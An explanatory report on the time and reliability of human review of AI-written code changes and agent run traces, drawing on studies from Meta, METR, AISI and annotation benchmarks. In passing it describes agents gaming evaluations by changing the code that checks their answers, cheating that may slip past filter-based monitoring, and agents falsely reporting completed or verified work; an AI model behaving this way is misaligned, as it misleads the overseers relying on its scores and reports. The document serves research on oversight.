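To review a 3,000-line change in one hour, a reviewer would have to go three times as fast as the 1,000 lines an hour at which AgileConnection assumes that nobody is reading. The reviewer could instead read 300 lines properly and trust the other 2,700, or ask the author to split the change. Splitting it into ten changes of 300 lines makes each sitting shorter, but reviewing them all still takes ten hours at 300 lines an hour.

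If the change took its author 80 hours to write, ten hours of review give a review ratio of 0.125. At 200 lines an hour the ratio is 0.19, and at 500 it is 0.075. (The 80 hours are only an illustration, because none of these studies measured how long the changes took to write.)

Most of the research software engineers surveyed in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* reported spending up to five hours a week on reviews. At 300 lines an hour, five hours cover 1,500 lines, so the 3,000-line change would take up two weeks of reviewing time. The survey's answer options described reviews of more than 200 lines as "very large", though 200 lines take only 40 minutes at this rate.

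The weekly load at Cisco works out to be similar. Reading 3.2 million lines once at 400 lines an hour takes 8,000 hours, or a little under four hours a week for each of 50 developers over ten months. The developers could therefore have read everything at the recommended speed if each change had only one reviewer and they were willing to split the average review into several sittings. With two reviewers per change, each developer would have needed more than seven hours a week.

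### Why calendar time misleads

Calendar time can be hundreds of times longer than active time. *Five Types of Review* gives the example of colleagues on different continents who review code by email. If each reply takes a day, a review that needs thirty minutes of active time can take five days, or 240 times as long. For a 150-line change, the inspection rate would be 300 lines an hour based on active time, but only 1.25 based on calendar time.

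An experiment at Meta shows the same problem on a larger scale. Rigby and colleagues suspected a bystander effect, in which nobody acts because everyone expects someone else to. In spring 2023 they randomly divided 12,500 authors into two groups, and the system assigned an individual reviewer to team requests from only one of them. Naming an individual reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%.

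Calendar time can fall without anyone reading faster. Suppose a 300-line change used to wait 19 hours and then take one hour to read, for a total of 20 hours. If reviewers start 2.3 hours sooner and still take an hour to read it, the total falls by 11.6%, to 17.7 hours. Anyone who estimated reading speed from the total would wrongly conclude that reviewers had become 13% faster.

Rigby and colleagues also chose a guardrail measure, one that should not get worse. Meta can stop an experiment early if it does. The only guardrail they list for this experiment is viewing time on the review page, because they worried that reviewers who had not volunteered would approve changes without looking at them properly. Viewing time didn't fall significantly, so they introduced the system for all changes that authors send only to a team.

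Viewing time is a reasonable check on whether people rush, but it doesn't measure the quality of a review. A reviewer can keep the page open for just as long and understand less, particularly if the system has chosen someone who knows the code less well. The number of bugs that escaped review would have been a useful second check, although such bugs can take months to appear. Viewing time may also have fallen by an amount too small to be statistically significant.

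Meta also uses viewing time in one of its systems for recommending reviewers, which predicts who will review a change. The most useful input is how long each candidate has spent looking at the author's changes in the past 90 days. It accounts for 34% of the prediction, compared with 5% for how often the candidate has worked on the same files. In another experiment at Meta, meant to spread reviews more evenly, Rigby and colleagues measured each person's workload by the time they had spent looking at changes in the past week. They found that a few people do much of the reviewing. The average hours per developer is therefore a poor guide to the busiest reviewers, who have the most reason to hurry.

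The length of a reviewer's queue strongly affects the calendar time a review takes. Someone with ten reviews waiting may read each one as fast as someone with a single review, but the tenth author has to wait for the other nine. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of the browser engine WebKit in which reviews took longer when reviewers had more of them waiting. Microsoft recommended reviewers with fewer open reviews, and review times improved by 14–21%, depending on the project. Ericsson tried a similar system on past data, then examined 47 changes by hand and decided that it wouldn't reduce either the delay or the workload.

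Kansab's doctoral thesis measures review effort by how much the code changes after its author submits it, rather than by time. It uses review records from two companies and from open-source projects on GitLab. This measure leaves out time spent waiting, and a model could predict it fairly well as soon as the code was submitted. But it mostly captures the work that a review creates for the author. If a reviewer spends ten hours on a 3,000-line change and finds nothing to correct, the measured effort is zero.

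## Reviewing code changes written by AI

Reviewers may spend less time on an AI-written code change than on a colleague's because the change is easier to judge, or because they examine it less carefully. The time they spend can therefore be very different from the time needed to examine the change to a given standard. If a change needs an hour of review and someone approves it after ten minutes, a log records only the ten minutes.

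Researchers have mostly measured the time reviewers spend, and usually only through merge times and numbers of comments. In one of the few direct measurements, a trial by Becker and colleagues, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output on tasks where they could use AI. They also wrote code themselves, so this figure isn't a review ratio. In addition, they were checking output they had just requested, whereas a colleague seeing the finished change for the first time also has to learn the task. METR's 2026 follow-up does little to update the figure because its time records were unreliable for people running several agents at once.

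Other experiments have tested how people treat code when they believe an AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In one, 28 participants checked code more in some respects when they knew that a language model had written it. In another, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Labelling it as AI-written had no clear effect, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Such experiments can isolate the effect of the label by showing everyone the same code, so they don't measure whether the code that AI systems actually write takes longer to check.

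### What maintainers would merge

A March 2026 METR study came close to measuring review time. Four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. All the changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and METR didn't tell the maintainers where each one came from.

For each change, the maintainers recorded how long the review took and estimated how long they would need to write a proper version from scratch. These times would give the ratio of review time to writing time for AI and human changes to the same projects, but METR's main results don't include them.

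METR focuses on how often the maintainers would merge a change. On average, the AI models' merge rate was 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the benchmark's automated tests, after adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had previously merged all of them. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% counts as 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

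A low acceptance rate can raise total review time even if each round of review is quick. Before the adjustment, the maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. If a change's chance of approval stayed the same in every round, an AI change would need two to three rounds on average and a human change about 1.5.

That comparison favors the human changes, because they were finished versions and each model had only one attempt. A person's first draft would presumably also have done worse than 68%. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems the maintainers found, such as code that ignored a project's conventions.

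The missing times would also be little guide to long reviews, because the human changes averaged about 17 lines, which take three and a half minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so the maintainers had more reason to be thorough than volunteers usually have.

### More code for the same reviewers

Even if AI-written changes take no more time per line to review, reviewers now have many more lines to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines per code change that people added to Meta's code base grew by 106% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents.

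If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines a month (2.06 × 1.51). Reviewers who spent the same hours as before would have 68% less time per line. Someone who used to read 300 lines an hour would need to read about 930, which is close to the speed at which AgileConnection assumes nobody is looking at the code.

At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. But a queue can grow even if each review takes no more active time than before.

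Meta responded by no longer having people review some of the changes. Its system RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) puts most AI-written changes through three checks. First, fixed rules exclude changes to sensitive areas, such as open-source code. A risk model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 20% of changes pass, or the safest 50% if they come from an automated source with a good record. Finally, a language model checks that the code contains only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, and must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes that pass all three checks enter the code base after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Changes that fail any check go to a human reviewer.

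RADAR also handles some changes written by people, under stricter limits. In total it has reviewed about 535,000 changes and added 332,000 of them to the code base. If a person would have taken five minutes to review each added change, the system has saved about 27,600 hours of review. The real saving is unknown, partly because people still review some of the changes afterwards.

Adams and colleagues also compare RADAR's changes with those that people reviewed. The median time a change spent waiting for review or under review was 35% lower with RADAR. They claim that the median time from submission to closing fell by "over 330%", but a fall of 100% would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70%.

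Both measures are calendar times. RADAR also selects low-risk changes, which people might have approved faster too. This selection helps explain why developers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and why those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

Automatic approval also makes later measurements of review time harder to interpret. If half of all changes take five minutes to review and half take 45, the average is 25 minutes. If a system then approves all the five-minute changes automatically, the average for the remaining reviews is 45 minutes, even though nobody reads more slowly.

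### Merge times and comments on GitHub

Studies of public pull requests on GitHub cover far more changes, but their findings conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged agents' changes several times faster than people's changes and discussed them less, even per line.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by people, matched by repository and period. All five agents' changes merged faster on average than human changes, but the differences were small. OpenAI's Codex was one of the two agents with the clearest difference, and a randomly chosen Codex change merged sooner than a randomly chosen human one about 60% of the time. But changes from four of the five agents drew more comments on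 average than human changes.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used data from the same collection, AIDev, in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They found that agents' changes had slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge than people's changes.

Some of the conflict may come from the mix of agents. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent changes merged within a minute. The rate was 42.9% for Codex but under 2% for the other agents combined, including 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Codex wrote about 65% of all the changes and, by these figures, about 98% of those that merged within a minute. An average over all agents therefore mainly describes how people use Codex.

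The median change that merged within a minute had 68 changed lines, which would take nearly 14 minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. Nobody can have properly reviewed most of these changes after submission. But the developer may have read the code in the agent's interface before opening the pull request, in which case the time recorded on GitHub doesn't include that review.

Time to merge also depends heavily on things other than the code. Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict it from information available at submission, including the change's size and description and the repository's popularity. Their model explained only 12% of the variation. They suggest that much of the rest comes from how busy reviewers are and how each project works.

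Comment counts measure reviewers' work more directly, and they have fallen relative to the amount of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines merged pull requests in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on changes with signs of AI use as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. For changes without such signs, the figure was 46%.

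Reviewers may be giving each line less attention because there is more code, rather than because they are putting in less effort. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 2.8 times as much code as before. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on all this code as they did on the smaller amount, the rate per line would fall to 35% of its earlier level, which is about what happened to the AI changes. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, so the close match may be partly luck.

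The similar fall for the other changes is also hard to interpret. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests and treat this as a minimum, so the comparison group probably contains a lot of AI-written code. Comments also don't measure the time reviewers spend on code they find nothing wrong with.

### Who gets a review

In Bodkin and colleagues' data, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use. The rate for changes with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when every contributor counts equally.

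Suppose, for example, that one person submits 90 AI changes and 70% of them get a review, while nine other people submit ten AI changes each and 80% of those get a review. The review rate is 75% across all the AI changes, but 79% when the ten people's rates are averaged. If 80% of human changes get a review, the gap between human and AI changes is five points by the first measure and one point by the second.

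Counting every change equally is right for measuring how much unreviewed code enters a project, but counting every contributor equally is better for finding out whether reviewers generally treat AI changes differently. It seems that they don't, and that a few prolific contributors account for the gap. These figures exclude the most automated accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024.

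In Agarwal and colleagues' data too, whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' changes, compared with 21.5% for human changes. The share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human changes. This looks like a return to normal scrutiny only if the person who wrote the prompt is an adequate reviewer.

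### Easier to review, or less examined?

Evidence suggests that at least some AI changes are easier to review. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents did mostly repetitive, well-structured work, and that projects merged their changes most readily for narrow tasks such as updating documentation or build settings. Agents' merged changes introduced bugs about as often as human ones, or less often. In Dao and colleagues' data, the changes that merged within a minute were smaller than the rest and touched critical configuration files less often.

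These findings don't rule out careless reviews. If agents get the easier tasks, their changes should contain fewer bugs than human ones, so an equal bug rate could mean that reviewers miss more of the bugs in agents' changes. The researchers also could count only bugs that someone had found and traced to a particular change.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving reviewers AI and human solutions to the same issues, with known faults, without saying who wrote them. The researchers would record active time and the share of faults found. If reviewers finished the AI changes faster, finding the same share of faults would mean that the AI changes were easier to review, while finding a smaller share would mean that the faster reviews were incomplete. METR's maintainers already produced part of this data when they reviewed AI and human changes without knowing the source and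 noted their times, but METR had no list of the faults in those changes.

Companies could also use everyday reviews to find out whether reviewers give AI changes less time and whether that lets more bugs through. They could compare AI and human changes of similar size and risk by how long reviewers have them open, which Meta already records for each change, and by how many bugs appear later.

A reviewer may also need more time when the codebase is large, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that at least 6.5% of review comments on agents' changes mentioned existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. These comments were more common in larger repositories. The pattern was similar for people's changes, so a fair comparison between agents' and people's changes has to use the same repositories.

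### What reviewers say takes longer

Surveys give some idea of how code review has changed, but not how long each review takes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending 6–10 hours a week on reviews, enough to cover 1,800 to 3,000 lines at 300 lines an hour.

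The survey asked how often various problems came up and whether they had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

| Problem | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
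| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

These answers suggest that larger and poorly explained changes take longer to review properly, but many respondents feel more rushed and review less thoroughly than they would like. If both are true, recorded review times could stay the same while the quality of the reviews gets worse.

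Descriptions of code changes seem to have improved, even though understanding a change often takes longer. One explanation is that AI systems write fuller descriptions, but authors who haven't studied the code can't answer questions about it. In the interviews, some developers complained that authors simply passed review comments on to their agents. One said that an author's good record used to justify a lighter review, but that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work.

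The respondents compared their current work with their memory of an earlier period. Such comparisons may be unreliable, since the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. Only 9% of the people Newman and colleagues invited gave usable answers, and those who find reviewing a burden may have been more likely to reply. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 practitioners and also found complaints about the burden of code review among frequent AI users, even though those users reported finishing tasks faster.

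Rahman and colleagues asked 239 reviewers to compare changes written by people with changes written mainly by AI. For AI changes, 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% would usually block an AI change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Blocking a change lengthens the calendar time for review and often means another round.

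The reviewers also ranked eight activities by how much time they took. Running the code and checking the tests ranked higher for AI-written changes, while inferring the author's intent from the description and writing feedback ranked lower. The rankings don't measure total review time, since a reviewer who spent half as long on every activity would give the same order.

But some reported methods are slow. Of the reviewers, 20.5% said they would rewrite at least part of an AI change themselves to check difficult logic, compared with 11.1% for a human change. Rewriting a whole change would take about as long as writing it from scratch, so the review ratio would be close to 1 and the AI would save almost no human time.

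## Reviewing the records of agent runs

Unlike a code change, a trace shows how an agent arrived at what it submitted. It typically contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and the tools' outputs, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested agents based on nine models on 71 hacking challenges and collected 6,390 traces, many of them as long as a novel. If 1,000 of them had 100,000 words each, reading those once at 238 words a minute would take about 7,000 hours.

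People still need to read some traces, because a score doesn't show why a run failed. One of AISI's agents refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a pass rate counts these attempts as failures even if the agent could have solved the challenge.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

Suppose someone gives an agent a folder of weather data and asks for the average daily rainfall in 2025. The trace might look like this:

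| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the files | One file for 2024 and one for 2025 |
| 2 | Opened the 2024 file | 366 rows |
| 3 | Averaged the column "rain" | Error: no such column |
| 4 | Averaged the column "rain_mm" | 2.8 |
| 5 | Reported 2.8 mm for 2025 and wrote that it had checked the year | |

A reviewer might only have to decide whether a run succeeded, which someone who knows the right answer can do from the last step alone. But longer tasks can have many requirements. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a run on a desktop computer as a success only if it meets every criterion on a list.

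Scoring a short run can still be quick. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives an internal estimate, not a measurement, of six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice agent on eight criteria.

Finding the step where the run went wrong is harder. In the example it is step 2, but a reviewer would see the error there only by noticing the file name or remembering that 2024 was a leap year. In the real failed runs that Hu and colleagues examined, the error became visible a median of 17 steps after the step that caused it. One agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3, but the problem became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

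Researchers usually look for the earliest decisive error. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and continued correctly from there. Step 5 also meets this definition, because the agent could still have checked the year and started again, but step 2 is the earliest decisive error.

Labeling every error is the most laborious job. In the example, the reviewer must also label the wrong column name in step 3, which the agent repaired, and the false claim in step 5. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about step 4, where the agent did the right calculation on the wrong data.

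### Labelling every error

For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging label 148 traces. In most of them, agents were answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that often requires searching the web, and in the rest they were trying to fix software issues from SWE-bench Lite.

The annotators went through every call to a model or tool in order. For each error, they recorded its location and type, the evidence for it, a description and how much it mattered. They also rated each run from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, planning and how well the agent had followed instructions. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run.

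Annotating a GAIA trace took 30 minutes on average, and a SWE-bench trace took 40. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes each. This brings the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace, with checking taking at least two thirds of the time. These figures are probably estimates rather than logged times, since they are all multiples of ten.

The table below groups the review times by trace length. A span is one logged operation, such as a tool call, and is roughly what other studies call a step. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words.

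| | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average spans per trace | 8.3 | 32.6 |
| Average tokens per trace | 287,000 | 617,000 |
| Annotation: minutes per span | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Annotation: minutes per 1,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| With four checks: minutes per span | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| With four checks: minutes per 1,000 tokens | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Four seconds (0.06 minutes) is too short to read 1,000 tokens, which takes more than three minutes at 238 words a minute. The time is so short partly because the raw files contain a lot of technical data and probably repeat the conversation so far at every call to the model. If a trace has 33 steps that each add the same amount of text, and each step's record repeats everything before it, the file is 17 times as long as the conversation. On that assumption, the average SWE-bench trace of 463,000 words has about 27,000 words without the repetition. Those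 would still take nearly two hours to read, so the annotators must have skimmed or skipped much of the text.

The average for GAIA is also misleading because a few traces are enormous. The longest has 7.5 million tokens, 26 times the average.

The times per span are uncertain for another reason. In the 63 traces that Deshpande and colleagues used to check agreement, GAIA traces averaged 21 spans and SWE-bench traces averaged 15. At these lengths, annotation would take 1.4 minutes per span for GAIA and 2.7 for SWE-bench. This reverses the order in the table, so we can't conclude that the steps in coding runs are quicker to check.

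In those 63 traces, the checkers changed 5.3% of the GAIA spans and 5.6% of the SWE-bench spans. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but people who edit existing labels are likely to leave doubtful ones alone. There is also little to change, because most spans contain no error. In the SWE-bench part of the dataset, only 19% of spans contain one. If the checked SWE-bench traces had a similar share, the number of changed spans was about 30% of the number with errors.

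The annotators didn't check anything outside the trace, such as web pages, and Deshpande and colleagues say that this would have taken longer.

Labelling a trace may take longer than doing the task. Kwa and colleagues timed people on four of the easier issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the geometric mean was 33 minutes. Annotating a trace for 40 minutes would therefore give a review ratio of 1.2, and annotating it for 120 minutes would give 3.6. These ratios are only illustrative, because the annotated and timed issues come from different sets. Someone who only wants a working fix would do better to test the code without reading the trace.

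Reviewers also find it hard to agree on what counts as an error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three computer-science students judged each of 1,373 steps in 50 failed runs. They had to cite evidence for every error, but their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.54). All three agreed on 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and the agents later repaired 62% of the non-decisive ones. A reviewer who labels every error therefore spends a lot of time on mistakes that didn't affect the outcome.

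### Finding the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best record of time spent finding the decisive error. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different roles work on a task together. Three experts had to name the agent responsible, the step where it made the mistake and the reason.

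The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling, or 84.3 hours in total. They reported these times themselves, as the guidelines required, but recorded them as they worked.

Each expert labelled an equal share of about 61 runs, which works out to 30, 30 and 23 minutes per run, or 27.5 on average. The experts also discussed every uncertain label until all three agreed, and then each reviewed another expert's labels. If the recorded hours include this work, a first reading took less than 27.5 minutes on average; otherwise, a finished label took more than that.

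*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of a Who&When run as 22.2 steps, so the experts spent about 1.2 minutes per step. But 126 of the runs had ten steps or fewer, while the others had up to 130. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also left out many runs from the system with the longest logs because those runs were too complex to annotate. The average would probably have been higher if they had kept them.

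The experts did much of the work outside the log. When an agent had searched the web without finding an answer, the expert had to visit the same websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts also had to follow each agent's reasoning and, when several agents had made mistakes, decide which one had caused the failure.

The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, or roughly 9 to 18 runs each. The instructions may have added to the doubt. Under the formal definition, the error to label is the earliest decisive one, but under the guidelines the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake. If one agent makes a small mistake at step 4 that causes the run to fail, and another makes a glaring mistake at step 20, the two rules can lead to different labels. The experts also had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious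 mistake.

### How often annotators agree on long runs

LongRCA Bench has much longer runs, averaging 156 steps. Its 1,140 failed runs include coding, travel planning and tasks on websites. The annotators, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, typically took 30–40 minutes per run, or 12 to 15 seconds per step. They had AI-written summaries to help them navigate the runs.

At least two students independently labeled 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs, steps up to five apart in another 10%, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Most disagreements were therefore large, and the students often blamed quite different events.

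The students also often disagreed about which agent was at fault. When both students blamed the same agent, they named the same step 59% of the time, compared with 4% when they blamed different agents. Reviewers can easily blame different agents when one agent gives a bad instruction and another carries it out. The rules for LongRCA Bench place the error at the instruction in such cases, but a reviewer first has to notice that the instruction was wrong.

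One of the runs shows how an error can survive several checks. An agent planning a trip misread hotel prices per night as prices for two nights, and did so for five hotels in a row, at steps 73 to 77. Later steps corrected a separate mistake in the budget but kept the wrong hotel price. The official answer for where the error occurred is step 73, although the agent eventually chose the hotel from step 74.

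Agreement of 40% is far better than chance, since two people picking steps at random from a 156-step run would match less than 1% of the time. Agreement was only 24.7% in an earlier practice round on 100 other runs. The students may have improved with practice, or the later runs may have been easier. Two experts settled the disagreements afterwards. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had just one valid label, so there was no second label to compare it with before the final quality check.

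Other studies report higher agreement. Qi and colleagues also had three annotators look for the earliest decisive error in each run. Pairs of annotators agreed 91.2% of the time on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 66.7% of the time on coding runs, which averaged 120 steps.

The 66.7% agreement on coding runs leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues started with 110 runs and dropped 24 on which no two annotators named the same step. Counting those as disagreements lowers the agreement to 52%. All three annotators named the same step in only about 43 of the 110 runs. They had also seen the same three suggestions from AI models beforehand, which could have led them to the same answer.

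Annotators can also agree more when they have a clear place to start. For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled coding runs themselves. They started from the failing test and worked backwards, asking at each stage which earlier decision had caused the problem. They had the correct solution and could run the code. Each person reviewed every agent's attempts at a given task, so they only had to learn that task once. On the runs that two people labelled, they agreed on the decisive step with a kappa of 0.73.

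*TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for agreement between annotators on coding runs that average 52 steps. The annotators also tested their answers by correcting the step they had chosen as the cause of the failure and letting the agent continue from there. A successful continuation is better evidence than a second person's opinion, though it doesn't prove that the step was the only cause.

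In *Failure as a Process* (2026), an AI model drafted labels for each failed run before two people reviewed the run. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. Because both started from the same draft, these figures probably overstate how much they would have agreed without it.

| Study | What annotators decided | Average steps | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
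| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Decisive step | 29 | 91% |
| *TrajAudit* | Decisive step | 52 | kappa 0.78 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Decisive step | 120 | 67%, or 52% with the dropped runs |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Decisive step | 156 | 40% |
| Qi and colleagues, pilot study | Every error | 27 | kappa 0.54 |

Kappa and the plain percentage are nearly the same for the decisive step, because annotators rarely agree by chance in a long run. Agreement falls as the runs get longer, but researchers also define steps differently, and a failing test or an unmet requirement gives the annotator more help than a bad travel plan does. The LongRCA Bench figure is the best guide for a reviewer who gets a long, unfamiliar trace with no suggested answer.

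Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had three experts label 50 research runs using a list of failure patterns. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, but only in the fifth round of discussion, after they had repeatedly revised the list. This shows that the experts could learn to apply the same categories, but new reviewers reading new runs might not agree as closely.

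Reviewers can also agree on the wrong step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares a careful human reader's labels with the agent's estimated chance of success at different points in the run. The reader wrongly flagged only one of ten successful runs. But of the 23 mistakes the reader marked in failed runs, only two fell in the interval where the agent's chances collapsed, and ten came after the run could no longer succeed.

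That result is worrying, though it comes from one reader. The two methods also measure slightly different things. If an agent nearly always makes the same mistake at step 20, its chance of success is already low at step 19, even though a correct action at step 20 would still make the run succeed. A reader who blames step 20 would therefore be wrong by this test, despite being right by the usual definition.

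### How METR reviews about 1,000 runs

METR has to decide whether the scores behind its time horizons are valid. It runs each agent six times on every task, which makes about 1,000 runs per evaluation. (With all 228 tasks in the current suite, it would be 1,368.)

Programs score the runs, but an agent can get a good score by cheating, for example by changing the code that checks its answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such cases, and people also flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the agents had a large enough token budget.

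The whole process typically takes at least one to two calendar weeks, including time spent setting up the model, choosing its tools, repairing broken tasks and restarting runs. The total is therefore a poor measure of how long the human reviewers spend on each run.

At TRAIL's pace of 30–40 minutes per run, annotating all 1,000 runs once would take one person 500 to 670 hours, or 12 to 17 working weeks. With the four rounds of checking, it would take about 1,830 to 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Finishing both the annotation and the checking in two weeks would require 23 to 25 people.

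METR's reviewers have a narrower job than TRAIL's annotators because they don't have to label every error, but METR's runs can be very long. Other researchers also avoid full readings because of length. The failed search runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, which would take about 3.4 hours to read as ordinary text. The researchers considered unguided reading too slow, so an AI model suggested where to look, and only one person labelled each run.

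Flagging greatly reduces the work. If METR flagged 5% of 1,000 runs and three people each spent 35 minutes on every flagged run, they would need about 88 hours in total. But nobody may look closely at a run in which the agent cheats in a way the filters don't recognise.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would give some protection. At 35 minutes each, 60 runs would take one person 35 hours. But even if all 60 were clean, up to about 5% of the 950 unflagged runs, or about 47, could still involve cheating, at the usual 95% confidence level.

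## How review time grows with length and difficulty

A sample is enough to estimate how often agents cheat, but someone who wants to rely on one particular output usually has to examine all of it. How long that takes depends on the output's length and on how hard it is to check. A simple model for the effect of length is

time = F + c × L^b.

F is the fixed time spent on things like learning the task and giving a verdict. L is the length in words, lines or steps, c sets the pace, and b is the growth exponent. Doubling the length multiplies the part of the time that depends on length by 1.4 if b is 0.5, by 2 if b is 1, and by 2.8 if b is 1.5.

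These differences become large when one output is much longer than another. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, and the part of that time that doesn't depend on length is negligible. Reviewing an output 100 times as long would take 5 hours if the exponent b is 0.5, 50 hours if it is 1, and 500 hours if it is 1.5.

To calculate b from two reviews, we subtract F from both times and compare the growth in time with the growth in length:

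b = ln((T₂ − F)/(T₁ − F)) / ln(L₂/L₁).

In the earlier example, a 10,000-word report took 127 minutes to review and a 20,000-word report took 239, including 15 fixed minutes each. Subtracting the fixed minutes leaves 112 and 224, so b is 1. If they aren't subtracted, b comes out as 0.91. At the same pace, reports of 1,000 and 2,000 words would take 26 and 37 minutes, and b would come out as 0.51 without the subtraction. Studies of short items can therefore make long reviews look much shorter than they are if the fixed minutes are left in.

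### What makes the exponent high or low

The exponent b is 1 when a reviewer reads straight through at a steady pace. Skimming doesn't necessarily change b. Someone who reads every third paragraph needs a third of the time at any length, which lowers only c. The exponent falls below 1 if people skip a larger share of longer outputs, or if the later parts are easier than the first. For example, a report that repeats the same analysis for 50 countries gets easier because the reviewer only has to understand the method once.

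The exponent b rises above 1 when the reviewer has to check parts against each other. Suppose each section of a report takes ten minutes to read, and comparing any two sections takes one minute. A report with 10 sections has 45 pairs and takes 145 minutes. A report with 20 sections has 190 pairs and takes 390 minutes, so b is 1.43 over this range.

*Longtonotes* (2022) describes a task in which annotators linked every mention of the same person or thing in a document, such as a name on page 1 and "she" on page 9. Longer documents took longer, partly because there was more to read and partly because there were more existing chains of mentions to choose from. The work took 400 hours in total.

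*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that checking time must grow at least in proportion to the size of the output, because a meaningful check has to cover some minimum share of it. That is reasonable if the reviewer wants to find every error. But checking time could stay constant if the reviewer only wants to estimate the error rate, because a random sample of 60 claims is about as informative for a report with 10,000 claims as for one with 1,000.

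### Studies that time individual items

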